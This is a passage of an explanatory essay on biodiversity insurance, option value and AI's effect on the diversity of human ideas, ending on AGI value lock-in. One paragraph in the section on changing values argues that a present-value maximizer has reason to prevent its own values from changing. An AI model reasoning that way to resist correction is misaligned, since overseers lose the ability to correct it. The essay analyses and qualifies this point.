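Ecologists have tested these ideas by sowing plots with different numbers of species. *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* (Tilman, Reich and colleagues, 2001) describes one such experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. The researchers sowed 168 plots, each nine meters square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species. They drew the species for each plot at random from a pool of 18 perennials and weeded out any others.

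By 1999 and 2000, the sixteen-species plots had 2.7 to 2.9 times as much plant mass as the average single-species plot. They also averaged 39 percent more mass above ground than the best single species, and 42 percent more when the researchers included roots. About half of them beat the best individual single-species plot. This is evidence that the species complemented one another. A plot with sixteen species is more likely to contain an especially productive one, which might take over and account for the whole gain, but in that case no mixture should do better than the best species grown alone. In 1997 few sixteen-species plots had beaten the best single-species plot, so a shorter experiment would have supported the explanation that one productive species caused the gain.

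Legumes and warm-season grasses seem to account for part of the advantage. In 2000, plots with neither group had an adjusted average of 342 grams of plant mass per square meter, compared with 564 with legumes alone, 832 with the grasses alone and 1,234 with both. If the two effects had added up, plots with both would have had 1,054 grams. The 180-gram difference fell just short of statistical significance for total mass, but the corresponding difference in above-ground mass was significant.

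Loreau and Andrew Hector published a way to separate the two explanations in 2001. They compare each species' yield in a mixture with what it would produce there if it did exactly as well as when grown alone. Let Mᵢ be the yield of species i alone, and let ΔRYᵢ be its yield in the mixture as a share of Mᵢ, minus the share expected from how much of it was sown. With N species, the mixture's gain over the expected yield is

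N × mean(ΔRY) × mean(M) + N × cov(ΔRY, M).

The first term is the complementarity effect, which is positive when species do better than expected on average. The second is the selection effect, which is positive when the species that yield most alone also gain most in the mixture. Here, cov is the covariance across species.

Suppose species A yields 400 grams alone and B yields 800, so an equal mixture should yield 600. The table shows two mixtures that both yield 800.

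| Mixture | Yield of A | Yield of B | Complementarity | Selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do well | 300 | 500 | 225 | −25 | 200 |
| B takes over | 0 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The gain is the same in both rows, but the species benefit from growing together only in the top row. Neither mixture yields more than B planted alone. The method also can't be used to identify why complementarity occurs, since sharing resources and helping a neighbor can produce the same numbers.

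The Jena Experiment in Germany shows how these effects develop over a longer period. Its *Main Experiment* started in 2002 on 82 plots, each 20 by 20 meters, with mixtures drawn from 60 grassland species. *Metabolomics Unravel Contrasting Effects of Biodiversity* reports that researchers also grew every species alone in a smaller plot. These single-species plots provide the yields that Loreau and Hector's method needs.

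*Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* (Wagg, Roscher and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 17 years of harvests from Jena. Plots with more species had larger complementarity effects and smaller selection effects, so dominance by a few strong species doesn't explain their higher yields. Productivity fell over the years in plots of every kind, fastest in those with one species and slowest in those with sixteen. Diversity's advantage therefore grew partly because the more diverse plots declined more slowly.

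### Why mixtures are steadier

The evidence on stability also comes from both sites. In *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) measured the stability of plots at Cedar Creek by dividing each plot's average plant mass over ten years by its standard deviation. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold in that time. After they removed long-term trends, the most diverse plots were about 70 percent more stable than single-species plots. In the variance formula, sixteen equally abundant species would produce a gain of that size if r were about 0.3. Plots with more species were more stable as a whole, even though the individual species in them were less stable.

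Competition, in which one species expands into the space another leaves, appears to explain little of why mixtures have steadier yields than single species. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing effects of biodiversity arise from species-specific dynamics rather than interspecific interactions*, tested its effect with data from 34 grassland sites in Europe and North America. They combined the yearly yields of species grown alone into hypothetical mixtures whose members did not affect one another. These mixtures were already much steadier than the average single species. In the real mixtures, competition made species fluctuate less in step, but it also made each one fluctuate more, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

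This suggests that the stabilizing effect depends mostly on averaging over species that respond differently to the weather. Averaging could also work in systems unrelated to plants, whereas complementarity depends on how the parts interact.

Wider evidence supports the main result. Rodrigues, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship*, found that diversity was associated with stability in long-term monitoring data from several groups of organisms, though the reasons differed between groups. *Plant diversity enhances ecosystem multifunctionality via multitrophic diversity* combined 13 measures of ecosystem function from a grassland experiment and a subtropical forest experiment. Plant diversity improved the combined result, largely by supporting more diverse communities of other organisms. The Jena Experiment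 describes a broad consensus that diversity helps ecosystems function, but a limited understanding of the mechanisms.

### When one species does better

Cedar Creek's sixteen-species plots did unusually well against the best single species. In a 2007 review of 44 experiments, Bradley Cardinale and colleagues found that diverse mixtures produced more than the average single species in 79 percent of cases, but more than the best single species in only 12 percent. A farmer who knows which species is best and expects it to stay best would usually get more by planting it alone.

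The comparison is a little unfair to mixtures, because researchers identify the best species after the harvest, and the highest of many results tends to be partly luck. A forester choosing trees for the next eighty years can't know which species will do best, and for a long time spruce seemed the best choice.

The value of diversity also depends on what someone measures. At Cedar Creek, plant mass above ground depended on about 9 to 13 species, while total mass depended mainly on about four. Someone who cares about one rare flower would see it fluctuate more in a diverse plot, even as the total harvest becomes steadier. Plant mass also differs from usable food, since sixteen species of grass and clover can feed cattle but are of little use to a miller who needs wheat.

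The philosopher Donald Maier takes the objection further in *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (2012). He argues that the usual defenses credit diversity itself with benefits that come from particular organisms. If bees pollinate an orchard, their value to the farmer doesn't show that more kinds of insect would be better. Diversity also includes parasites and diseases, and by a simple count, the new race of corn blight increased it. Maier concludes only that biodiversity is a poor account of nature's value, not that nature has none.

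This is a strong objection to treating every increase in variety as a benefit, but it doesn't defeat the insurance argument, in which variety is valuable for a specific purpose. The variance formula applies whenever outputs are not perfectly correlated, whether or not diversity has any value in itself. But the insurance argument justifies keeping only variety that might plausibly help, and many rare species may never help.

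### Noah's budget

The economist Martin Weitzman treated preserving diversity as an optimization problem. In *On Diversity* (1992), he measured the diversity of a collection by how different its members are. A collection of one species has zero diversity. Each added species increases diversity by its distance from the nearest species already in the collection. The total can depend on the order in which species are added, so he used the largest possible total.

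Suppose two similar warblers are 1 unit apart, and each is 10 units from the tuatara, a reptile with no close living relatives. The total diversity is 11. Losing one warbler reduces it to 10, but losing the tuatara reduces it to 1. If the three species were equally common, the effective number of species would fall by the same amount whichever one was lost.

In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), Weitzman asked how to spend a limited conservation budget. When spending changes the chances of survival only slightly, he showed that it is best to rank species by

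(D + U) × ΔP/C.

D is the diversity that would disappear with the species, U is its direct value to people, ΔP is the improvement in its chance of survival, and C is the cost. Suppose U is zero for both the tuatara and a warbler, D is 10 for the tuatara and 1 for the warbler, and a million dollars would improve the tuatara's chances by 5 percentage points or the warbler's by 60. The warbler comes first, with a score of 0.6 per million dollars against the tuatara's 0.5, even though the tuatara is more distinctive. If the other warbler were already extinct, the remaining one would have a D of 10 and a score of 6.

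An optimizer can pursue diversity directly, as quality-diversity algorithms do. But Weitzman proved that the best conservation plan gives most species either full protection or none, for much the same reason that maximizing expected reward favors a single answer. Which species it protects also depends on how we measure the distance between them. A measure based on genes could favor different species than one based on ecological roles.

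### When variety is worth its cost

A diverse mixture has little insurance value if conditions never change, or if managers can predict them and switch in time, because managers can then choose whatever will do best. The benefit also depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose each of two crops yields 10 tonnes in nine years out of ten and nothing in the other, and their failures are independent. Planting one crop or half of each gives the same average of 9 tonnes, but planting both lowers the chance of losing everything from 10 percent to 1 percent. An optimizer that maximizes the average would rank the two options equally. *The Insurance Value of Biodiversity in the Provision of Ecosystem Services* describes diversity as insurance for risk-averse people.

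The same conditions apply to other optimizers. The six-legged robot needed its thousands of stored gaits only because a leg might fail in a way nobody could predict. A correct proof stays correct when circumstances change, so a mathematician who has one doesn't need a second as insurance, though a second might lead to new ideas. Using several AI models to check a decision is like planting several crops, and it gives little protection if the models all make the same mistake.

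These experiments are better evidence about the disadvantages of uniformity than about discovery. Researchers sowed known species and measured known quantities, and the results don't show that a mixed field produces more new kinds of plant. The fields and forests do provide evidence about how long recovery takes. Corn breeders could change their seed within a season or two because they still had lines with other cytoplasm. Forest owners who replant now will wait decades for mature trees, and many can't afford to start without subsidies, as Context reports.

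## The value of keeping an option open

In 1964, Burton Weisbrod asked whether a park that loses money should close. Economists have argued since then about how to value reserves like the corn breeders' other seed lines.

Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell Weisbrod's argument. A private owner runs a park of giant sequoias and can charge each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the fees don't cover the costs, the owner will close the park. But some people who have never visited might want to one day, and would pay something now to keep that possibility. The owner has no way to charge them, so the park may close even though it is worth more than it costs. Weisbrod thought this mattered most for things that people use rarely and unpredictably and that are very expensive to restart.

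The critic Long called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is the gap between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. The economist Lindsay defended Weisbrod and compared option value to an insurance premium. The version of option value that came out of this debate depends on people's attitudes to risk and, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, can be negative.

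In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified a different gain, from learning more before choosing, which doesn't depend on disliking risk. They considered whether to develop a natural area now or wait until its worth is clearer. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists often call the gain from learning before choosing "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from Weisbrod's concept.

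### Three plans for a valley

Suppose developing a valley now yields 10. Preserving it permanently yields 30 with probability 0.3, perhaps because one of its plants proves medically useful, and otherwise yields nothing. Preservation therefore yields 9 on average, so a simple comparison of expected yields favors development.

A third plan is to wait until research shows which case holds. The planner then keeps the valley if it is valuable and develops it late, for 9, if it proves worthless. This yields

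0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 9 = 15.3.

The full comparison favors waiting, although the planner's beliefs about the valley haven't changed.

Waiting is beneficial only if the choice can't be undone and the planner may learn something relevant before the later choice. If the planner could develop now and later restore the valley perfectly at no cost, that plan would yield at least 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, more than waiting would. Without the chance to learn, waiting yields only 9. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) similarly defines flexibility by the extra value available once "missing but knowable" information arrives.

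If P is the yield from preserving the valley and L is the yield from developing it late, the quasi-option value is

E[max(P, L)] − max(E[P], E[L]).

The first term is the average result when the planner learns before choosing, and the second is the result when the planner has to choose based on averages. The first can't be smaller, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. In the valley, the difference is 15.3 − 9 = 6.3.

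In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains that this measures the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. The planner's overall gain is only 5.3, because developing at once would have yielded 10, so the planner should pay at most 5.3 for the research.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Research may not give an answer in time, and delay may lose more value than in the first example. Without an answer, the planner's best choice is to preserve the valley, which yields 9 on average. If q is the chance of learning in time and L is no more than 9, waiting yields 9 + 0.7qL, while developing now still yields 10. The table shows several cases.

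| Chance of learning in time | Late development yields 9 | Late development yields 5 | Late development yields 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 10.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

Waiting is better whenever q times L exceeds about 1.43. With the original loss from delay, a 16 percent chance of learning is enough to make waiting better. If the planner is sure to learn, waiting is better even when delay destroys 85 percent of the value of development.

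*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. Developing first would beat waiting only if restoration brought back more than about 92 percent of the valley's value.

The planner should also develop at once if the project is profitable enough. For example, if developing now yielded 25 and developing late yielded 22.5, waiting would yield only 24.75. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never ruled this out. Irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, but they can still exceed its costs.

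Sometimes the planner can learn only by acting, so keeping options open can require experiments as well as restraint. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where finding out whether a site holds enough oil means drilling exploratory wells. Suppose that developing a tenth of the valley would reveal the value of the rest, and that nothing else would. If yields are proportional to area, this plan is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 15.3, or about 14.8, while leaving the whole valley alone is worth 9. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are unusual in conservation, because people learn about a plant's medical uses from research rather than from clearing its habitat. They are probably more common in other kinds of discovery. For example, it is hard to know whether a new kind of school works until somebody opens one.

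According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning discourages irreversible investment in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

The size of the gain varies a great deal in practice. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a partly hypothetical estimate for a mountain area in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of corn grows. It assumes a 25 percent chance that preserving the area would bring any benefit from a new kind of corn, and that this benefit would be at most $6.82 billion a year. Expected future benefits were higher from development ($3.111 billion) than from preservation ($0.763 billion), but the option value was still $0.328 billion. Development was therefore justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

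The OECD found few estimates based on real decisions. One study of forests in Costa Rica concluded that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit other countries, mattered much more. In a survey of only 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement.

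### Why a good planner needs no bonus for options

The planner who waits for 15.3 is maximizing expected value. The objective doesn't need an added preference for wild valleys or a ban on irreversible acts. A maximizer that correctly models its own uncertainty preserves an option whenever doing so has higher expected value than giving it up.

According to the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, quoted by the OECD, a decision maker who already plans for what later steps may reveal has no reason to calculate quasi-option value, because the best decision is already known. Adding it would count the same gain twice. In the case where developing now yields 25, the quasi-option value is 24.75 − 22.5 = 2.25. Adding that to the value of waiting would raise it from 24.75 to 27, and the planner would wrongly delay. Alignment methods that penalize lost options are better understood as protection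 against a faulty model.

An optimizer can go wrong by treating its specification as complete. Suppose its objective covers timber and electricity but gives a preserved valley no value. If the optimizer treats this as settled, it assigns zero probability to the valley being worth 30. It then estimates that waiting yields 9 and developing yields 10. More research can't help, because no result would change the estimate.

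A little doubt would be enough to change the decision. If p is the probability that the valley is worth 30, waiting yields 9 + 21p, which is more than 10 when p is above about 5 percent. The planner doesn't need to know which plant might be useful, only roughly how often such valleys contain something valuable. For wild relatives of crops, past discoveries offer some guidance on this. For a kind of value that nobody has thought of yet, the planner has little evidence, and a high enough guess could justify never developing anything.

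Development may also create options. Reiling and Anderson ask whether a project's output has option value, as the resource it destroys does. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the damage from warming may be irreversible. A rule against irreversible acts can't be used to choose between two courses of action that are both irreversible.

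### Learning that one's values were mistaken

So far the planner has learned facts about the valley but has kept measuring gains on the same scale. Suppose instead that the planner now cares only about income, but has a 30 percent chance of coming to believe that the valley's animals matter for their own sake. If that happened, the planner would preserve the valley and forgo the 9 from late development.

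By the planner's present values, that is a pure loss. Waiting yields 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is less than developing now would yield, and less than the 9 that late development would yield if something prevented the change of mind. The same reasoning that favors waiting to learn facts therefore gives someone who maximizes present values a reason to act before those values change, or to stop them from changing, even if the change would be moral growth.

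The original argument applies again if the planner treats present values as a fallible estimate of something else, such as what is right or what they would endorse after reflection. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the animals matter enough to make preservation worth 30, and expects further thought to settle the question. Waiting is then worth 15.3, as before.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a rule of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty*. When moral theories allow the comparison, a person should weight how good an act is under each theory by how likely that theory is to be right. The book includes a chapter on moral information.

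The figure of 30 is hard to justify. The planner can measure income in money, but no market or experiment shows how many units of income the animals' moral importance is worth. At 12, waiting yields 9.9 and the planner should develop, but at 13, waiting yields 10.2 and the planner should wait. MacAskill and colleagues propose that moral theories can share a single scale of value, but someone still has to decide where each theory's claims belong on that scale.

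It is also harder to tell whether a change in values is an improvement than whether a medicinal plant works, because other people can repeat a study of the plant. Someone's moral views may change because of a good argument, but also because of propaganda or because a new view is profitable. If a change of mind has nothing to do with what is right, the planner learns no more from it than from a study with random results.

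Uncertainty about future preferences raises a different problem, because tastes can change without anyone having been mistaken. If the planner wants to give later generations what they want, waiting will show what they prefer, and the original argument applies. But the decision may help form those preferences. People who grow up in a developed valley may not miss the wild one, while people who grow up beside the wild one may be glad it was kept. Either decision could then look right to the people who live with it, so their approval wouldn't show which was better.

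### Who will use the option?

Waiting also leaves the decision to whoever is in charge later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if people are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims, preserving their ability to recognize value and steer the future has great option value. Some philosophers have cited this option value as a reason to prevent human extinction, since extinction is irreversible and later generations may know more.

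Rozendal's *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a 2019 thesis, adds the condition that later decision makers must be able and motivated to act on what they have learned.

In the valley example, suppose the later planner makes the better choice with probability c, whether or not the valley is valuable. Waiting then has an expected value of 2.7 + 12.6c. This is better than developing now if c is above about 58 percent, so the later planner doesn't have to be very reliable.

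The result is very different if the mistakes come when the valley is valuable. Suppose the later planner will develop it whatever the research finds. This planner makes the right choice 70 percent of the time, because the valley is usually worthless. But waiting yields only 9, and the option to preserve has no value because nobody will use it.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same objection to the argument about extinction. Wise and well-coordinated people could decide to change course, but a future they controlled would seldom be terrible. In the worst futures, the people or machines in control would probably lack the motivation or ability to change course. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect such agents to make worse decisions than people could make today. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that civilizations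 spread across space might be too far apart to coordinate, even if they had good intentions.

This is a strong objection to the idea that survival alone keeps humanity's options open, but it does not make the option worthless. Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes in support, still thinks option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", partly because careful descendants may discover considerations nobody knows about today. The objection is also weaker for ordinary decisions, such as a town postponing building in a valley for five years, because much the same people will make the later choice.

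Bostrom himself calls for more than survival: he wants to improve people's ability to recognize value and to have a future humanity inclined to use its powers wisely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can influence the long-term future other than by changing existential risk. Improving later decisions may be one of them. In the valley, raising the later planner's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent would add about 2.5 to the value of waiting, while removing the entire loss from delay for the 60 percent planner would add only about 0.5.

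## How AI output changes the range of human ideas

Later generations can choose only among ideas they have come across, and AI models now supply many of those ideas. This could create a loop:

1. Many people ask the same few models for help and get similar suggestions.
2. People adopt some of these suggestions in their own writing and decisions.
3. Developers train later models on that writing, and on people's ratings of earlier models' replies.

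Each step can reduce variety or restore it. A provider can give different users different suggestions, users can reject or rework what they get, and developers can seek out training text that doesn't resemble their models' output. Researchers have tested the first two steps in controlled experiments, but there is much less evidence on the complete loop.

### Stories and essays written with AI

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each person to write alone or with the option of getting either one opening idea or up to five from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Compared with stories by people who wrote alone, novelty ratings were 5.4 percent higher when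 writers could get one idea and 8.1 percent higher when they could get five. Usefulness ratings, which covered qualities such as a story's chances of publication, were 3.7 and 9.0 percent higher. The gains were largest for writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test and small for those who had scored high.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's meaning with the average of the other stories written under the same condition. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they were offered five. The effect was modest, since similarity scores for stories written without AI ideas spanned 8.1 points.

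For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Writers had to request at least five suggestions per assisted essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions from each model.

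| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text written by the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Average similarity of essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct, at one cutoff | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output, but InstructGPT was also the newer model, so human feedback may not be the only cause. The narrowing came from the text the model supplied, since the text people wrote themselves was as varied with InstructGPT as without it. This suggests that more varied suggestions would remove much of the narrowing.

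Most other experiments also find that AI makes ideas less diverse, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites a brainstorming study in which 94 percent of AI-assisted toy designs overlapped in concept, compared with none of the designs by people alone. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimates that working with AI lowers the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.33. This estimate is based on only six experiments from four studies, and it falls to 0.66 when one outlier is left out. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover few combinations of AI systems, tasks and users.

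### When AI adds ideas to the pool

Doshi and Hauser compared people who used a tool with others who used the same tool, as did Padmakumar and He. This is the right comparison for predicting what would happen if everyone used the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool makes the whole pool of ideas less varied when only some people use it.

Suppose people working alone produce an effective number of eight plots, and people using a particular AI model produce four. If everyone uses the model, the number falls from eight to four. If only half of them use it, the number rises to about 11 when the model's four plots are all different from the original eight, and falls to about 7 when they are all among the eight. So the effect depends on how many people use the model and on whether its ideas are new to them.

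Some experiments have found that AI increases variety. Lai and colleagues describe one by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which seeing AI-generated ideas made people's ideas more different from one another, though no more creative individually. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) used 879 people and GPT-4o to study how stories changed over repeated rounds in networks of people, AI models, or both. Stories in the AI-only networks were the most diverse at first, but their diversity fell steadily. The mixed networks started at about the same level as the human-only ones, gained the most diversity, and finished as the most diverse. After a single round, the AI-only networks would have looked best, so one-off experiments may not predict what happens over time.

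A provider can also deliberately vary the suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots written under ten AI personas. It reports that the personas reduced the convergence, and suggests that the original result may have come from giving everyone the same version of a model. How people use the output also matters. In a study of an online art platform that Lai and colleagues cite, artists who actively explored and filtered AI images produced more novel work than similar artists who didn't use AI, while passive users showed no gain in novelty.

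### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger but less controlled study, covering 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, from support vector machines (an older method for classifying data) to recent chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to become the leader of a research project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

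Hao and colleagues measured breadth by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The diameter for a typical batch of papers that used AI was 4.63 percent smaller than for a typical batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which may lead to more duplicated work. The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, but the popularity and funding of a topic hardly did.

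These results are associations. Able or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner and would have done well without it. Hao and colleagues found that the career advantages persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but this comparison can't rule out differences that publication records don't capture. They acknowledge that they could not fully establish causation.

The figure of 4.63 percent compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. Only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI, too few to have narrowed science much unless they also drew other researchers away from neglected topics. AI papers might also look narrower simply because they share a method, but *When AI Meets Science* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI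 papers than among others, while papers that reported non-AI methods were about as diverse as papers that reported no method. However, "non-AI methods" is a broad category, and papers that share a single technique, such as electron microscopy, might be less diverse.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked instead for narrowing over time. They measured how much pairs of papers differed in vocabulary and scientific terms, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics after chatbots became popular in late 2022. It fell in computer science, but the fall had begun years earlier and slowed slightly after 2021. In the health and life sciences, it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of the apparent decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock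 phrases about things like licensing and author contributions.

This null result gives some reason to doubt claims that language models have already made science more uniform. It is weaker evidence that they have had no effect. Two randomly chosen papers have so little in common that the measure stays near its maximum, so a shift within a specialty could easily go unnoticed.

Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports that arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet gone through a journal, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes the increase partly to AI tools. On October 1 arXiv introduced a stopgap limit on submissions, which 闻乐 (2026) reports is two per person per month. 闻乐 also reports that arXiv's complaints include "salami papers", which divide one piece of research into several thin ones. Times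 Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. These totals are weak evidence about the range of ideas, since dividing one study into four papers quadruples the count without adding a finding.

### A tool that widened research

AI can also direct scientists toward neglected subjects. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which biologists previously had to work out by experiment. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development.

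This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' explanation. If scientists use AI where data is plentiful, a tool that analyzes existing data will draw them toward well-studied subjects, while a tool that supplies missing data can draw them away. The tool's capability may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar work easier, which encourages small advances, while highly capable AI encourages more novel research. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) similarly treats the narrowing as evidence about current tools, since better ones might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. Most of Hao and colleagues' data predates chatbots, so it can't show whether newer systems will narrow or broaden research.

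### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the full loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. In their mathematical model, an AI and a group of users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements and consults the AI, which learns only from the users. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice.

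Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. If every user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI adds up the reports and reaches (N − 1)λ₁. Each user then takes on λ₂ times that amount. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies old confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a wrong answer whenever the product is greater than 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the repeated evidence counts for less on each trip and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. After ten trips, the original evidence counts about a million times over, and new measurements can't correct its errors.

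This condition seems easy to meet with millions of users, but only if the weights stay the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each member of a large group less. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI more than their own judgment. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

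The simulations used conversation instead of equations. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, held opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted another copy. They regarded it as an expert, but it only summarized their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the range, so the mechanism can work in ordinary language. But the result is weak evidence of how people would behave, because one model played every part, the researchers told the copies how much to trust the expert, and no new evidence arrived.

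Qiu and colleagues then analyzed WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downward on the main measure at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

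The data is consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't establish one. Three dates is a small sample, and a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human text. People's messages also reflect what they want help with, which may differ from what they believe. And a loss of variety wouldn't by itself show that people had settled on a false belief, because in the mathematical model opinions also converge when everyone approaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized trials.

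### Users who kept their agents original

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents post, although people set them up and guide them. Lai and colleagues collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June 2026 and focused on 30,076 regularly active agents. They measured how much an agent's posts differed in meaning within a week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. The agents also became slightly more like one another, while Reddit users showed neither change.

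About 13 percent of agents were exceptions to the trend, ranking in the top fifth both for the variety of their own posts and for their difference from other agents. Lai and colleagues interviewed the owners of 11 agents, some highly original and some more typical, and surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive ones. Among owners whose agents were more varied than the median, 69 percent named originality as one of their main criteria for judging the agent, compared with 39 percent of the rest.

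Owners in both groups noticed repetition, and they adjusted their agents about equally often, but they differed more in what they changed. Among owners who had made changes, 39 percent of those with more varied agents had most recently altered the agent's model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6 percent of the others. One owner described this as giving the agent "a library card". Another widened an agent's subject from food prices to finance after its replies became repetitive.

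The study can't show that these habits caused the originality. Lai and colleagues chose owners partly by how original their agents already were, the agents ran on different models, and all 11 people interviewed were men. The difference in how owners valued originality was barely statistically significant.

In weeks when original agents made up a larger share of a community, the other agents' posts were also more varied, by about 0.3 percent for each extra percentage point of share. The original agents may have inspired the others, or a lively topic may have affected them all.

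## Fixing values early and leaving them open

People can still undo much of the narrowing that today's AI may cause, because owners can give an agent new sources of information and developers can retrain a model. But some researchers argue that a society could fix its values for millions of years if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the work an institution needs to survive.

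### How values could become permanent

The argument starts with how values could be stored. Laws and scriptures preserve only part of what their writers wanted, and later readers interpret them differently. A society with AGI could preserve whole artificial minds and ask them to judge new cases. Error correction can also keep digital copies intact for a very long time. Suppose an archive keeps nine copies of a trillion-bit record, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a program resets every bit to the value held by most of the copies. If the errors are independent, the chance of any lasting error in a million years is about one in eight billion.

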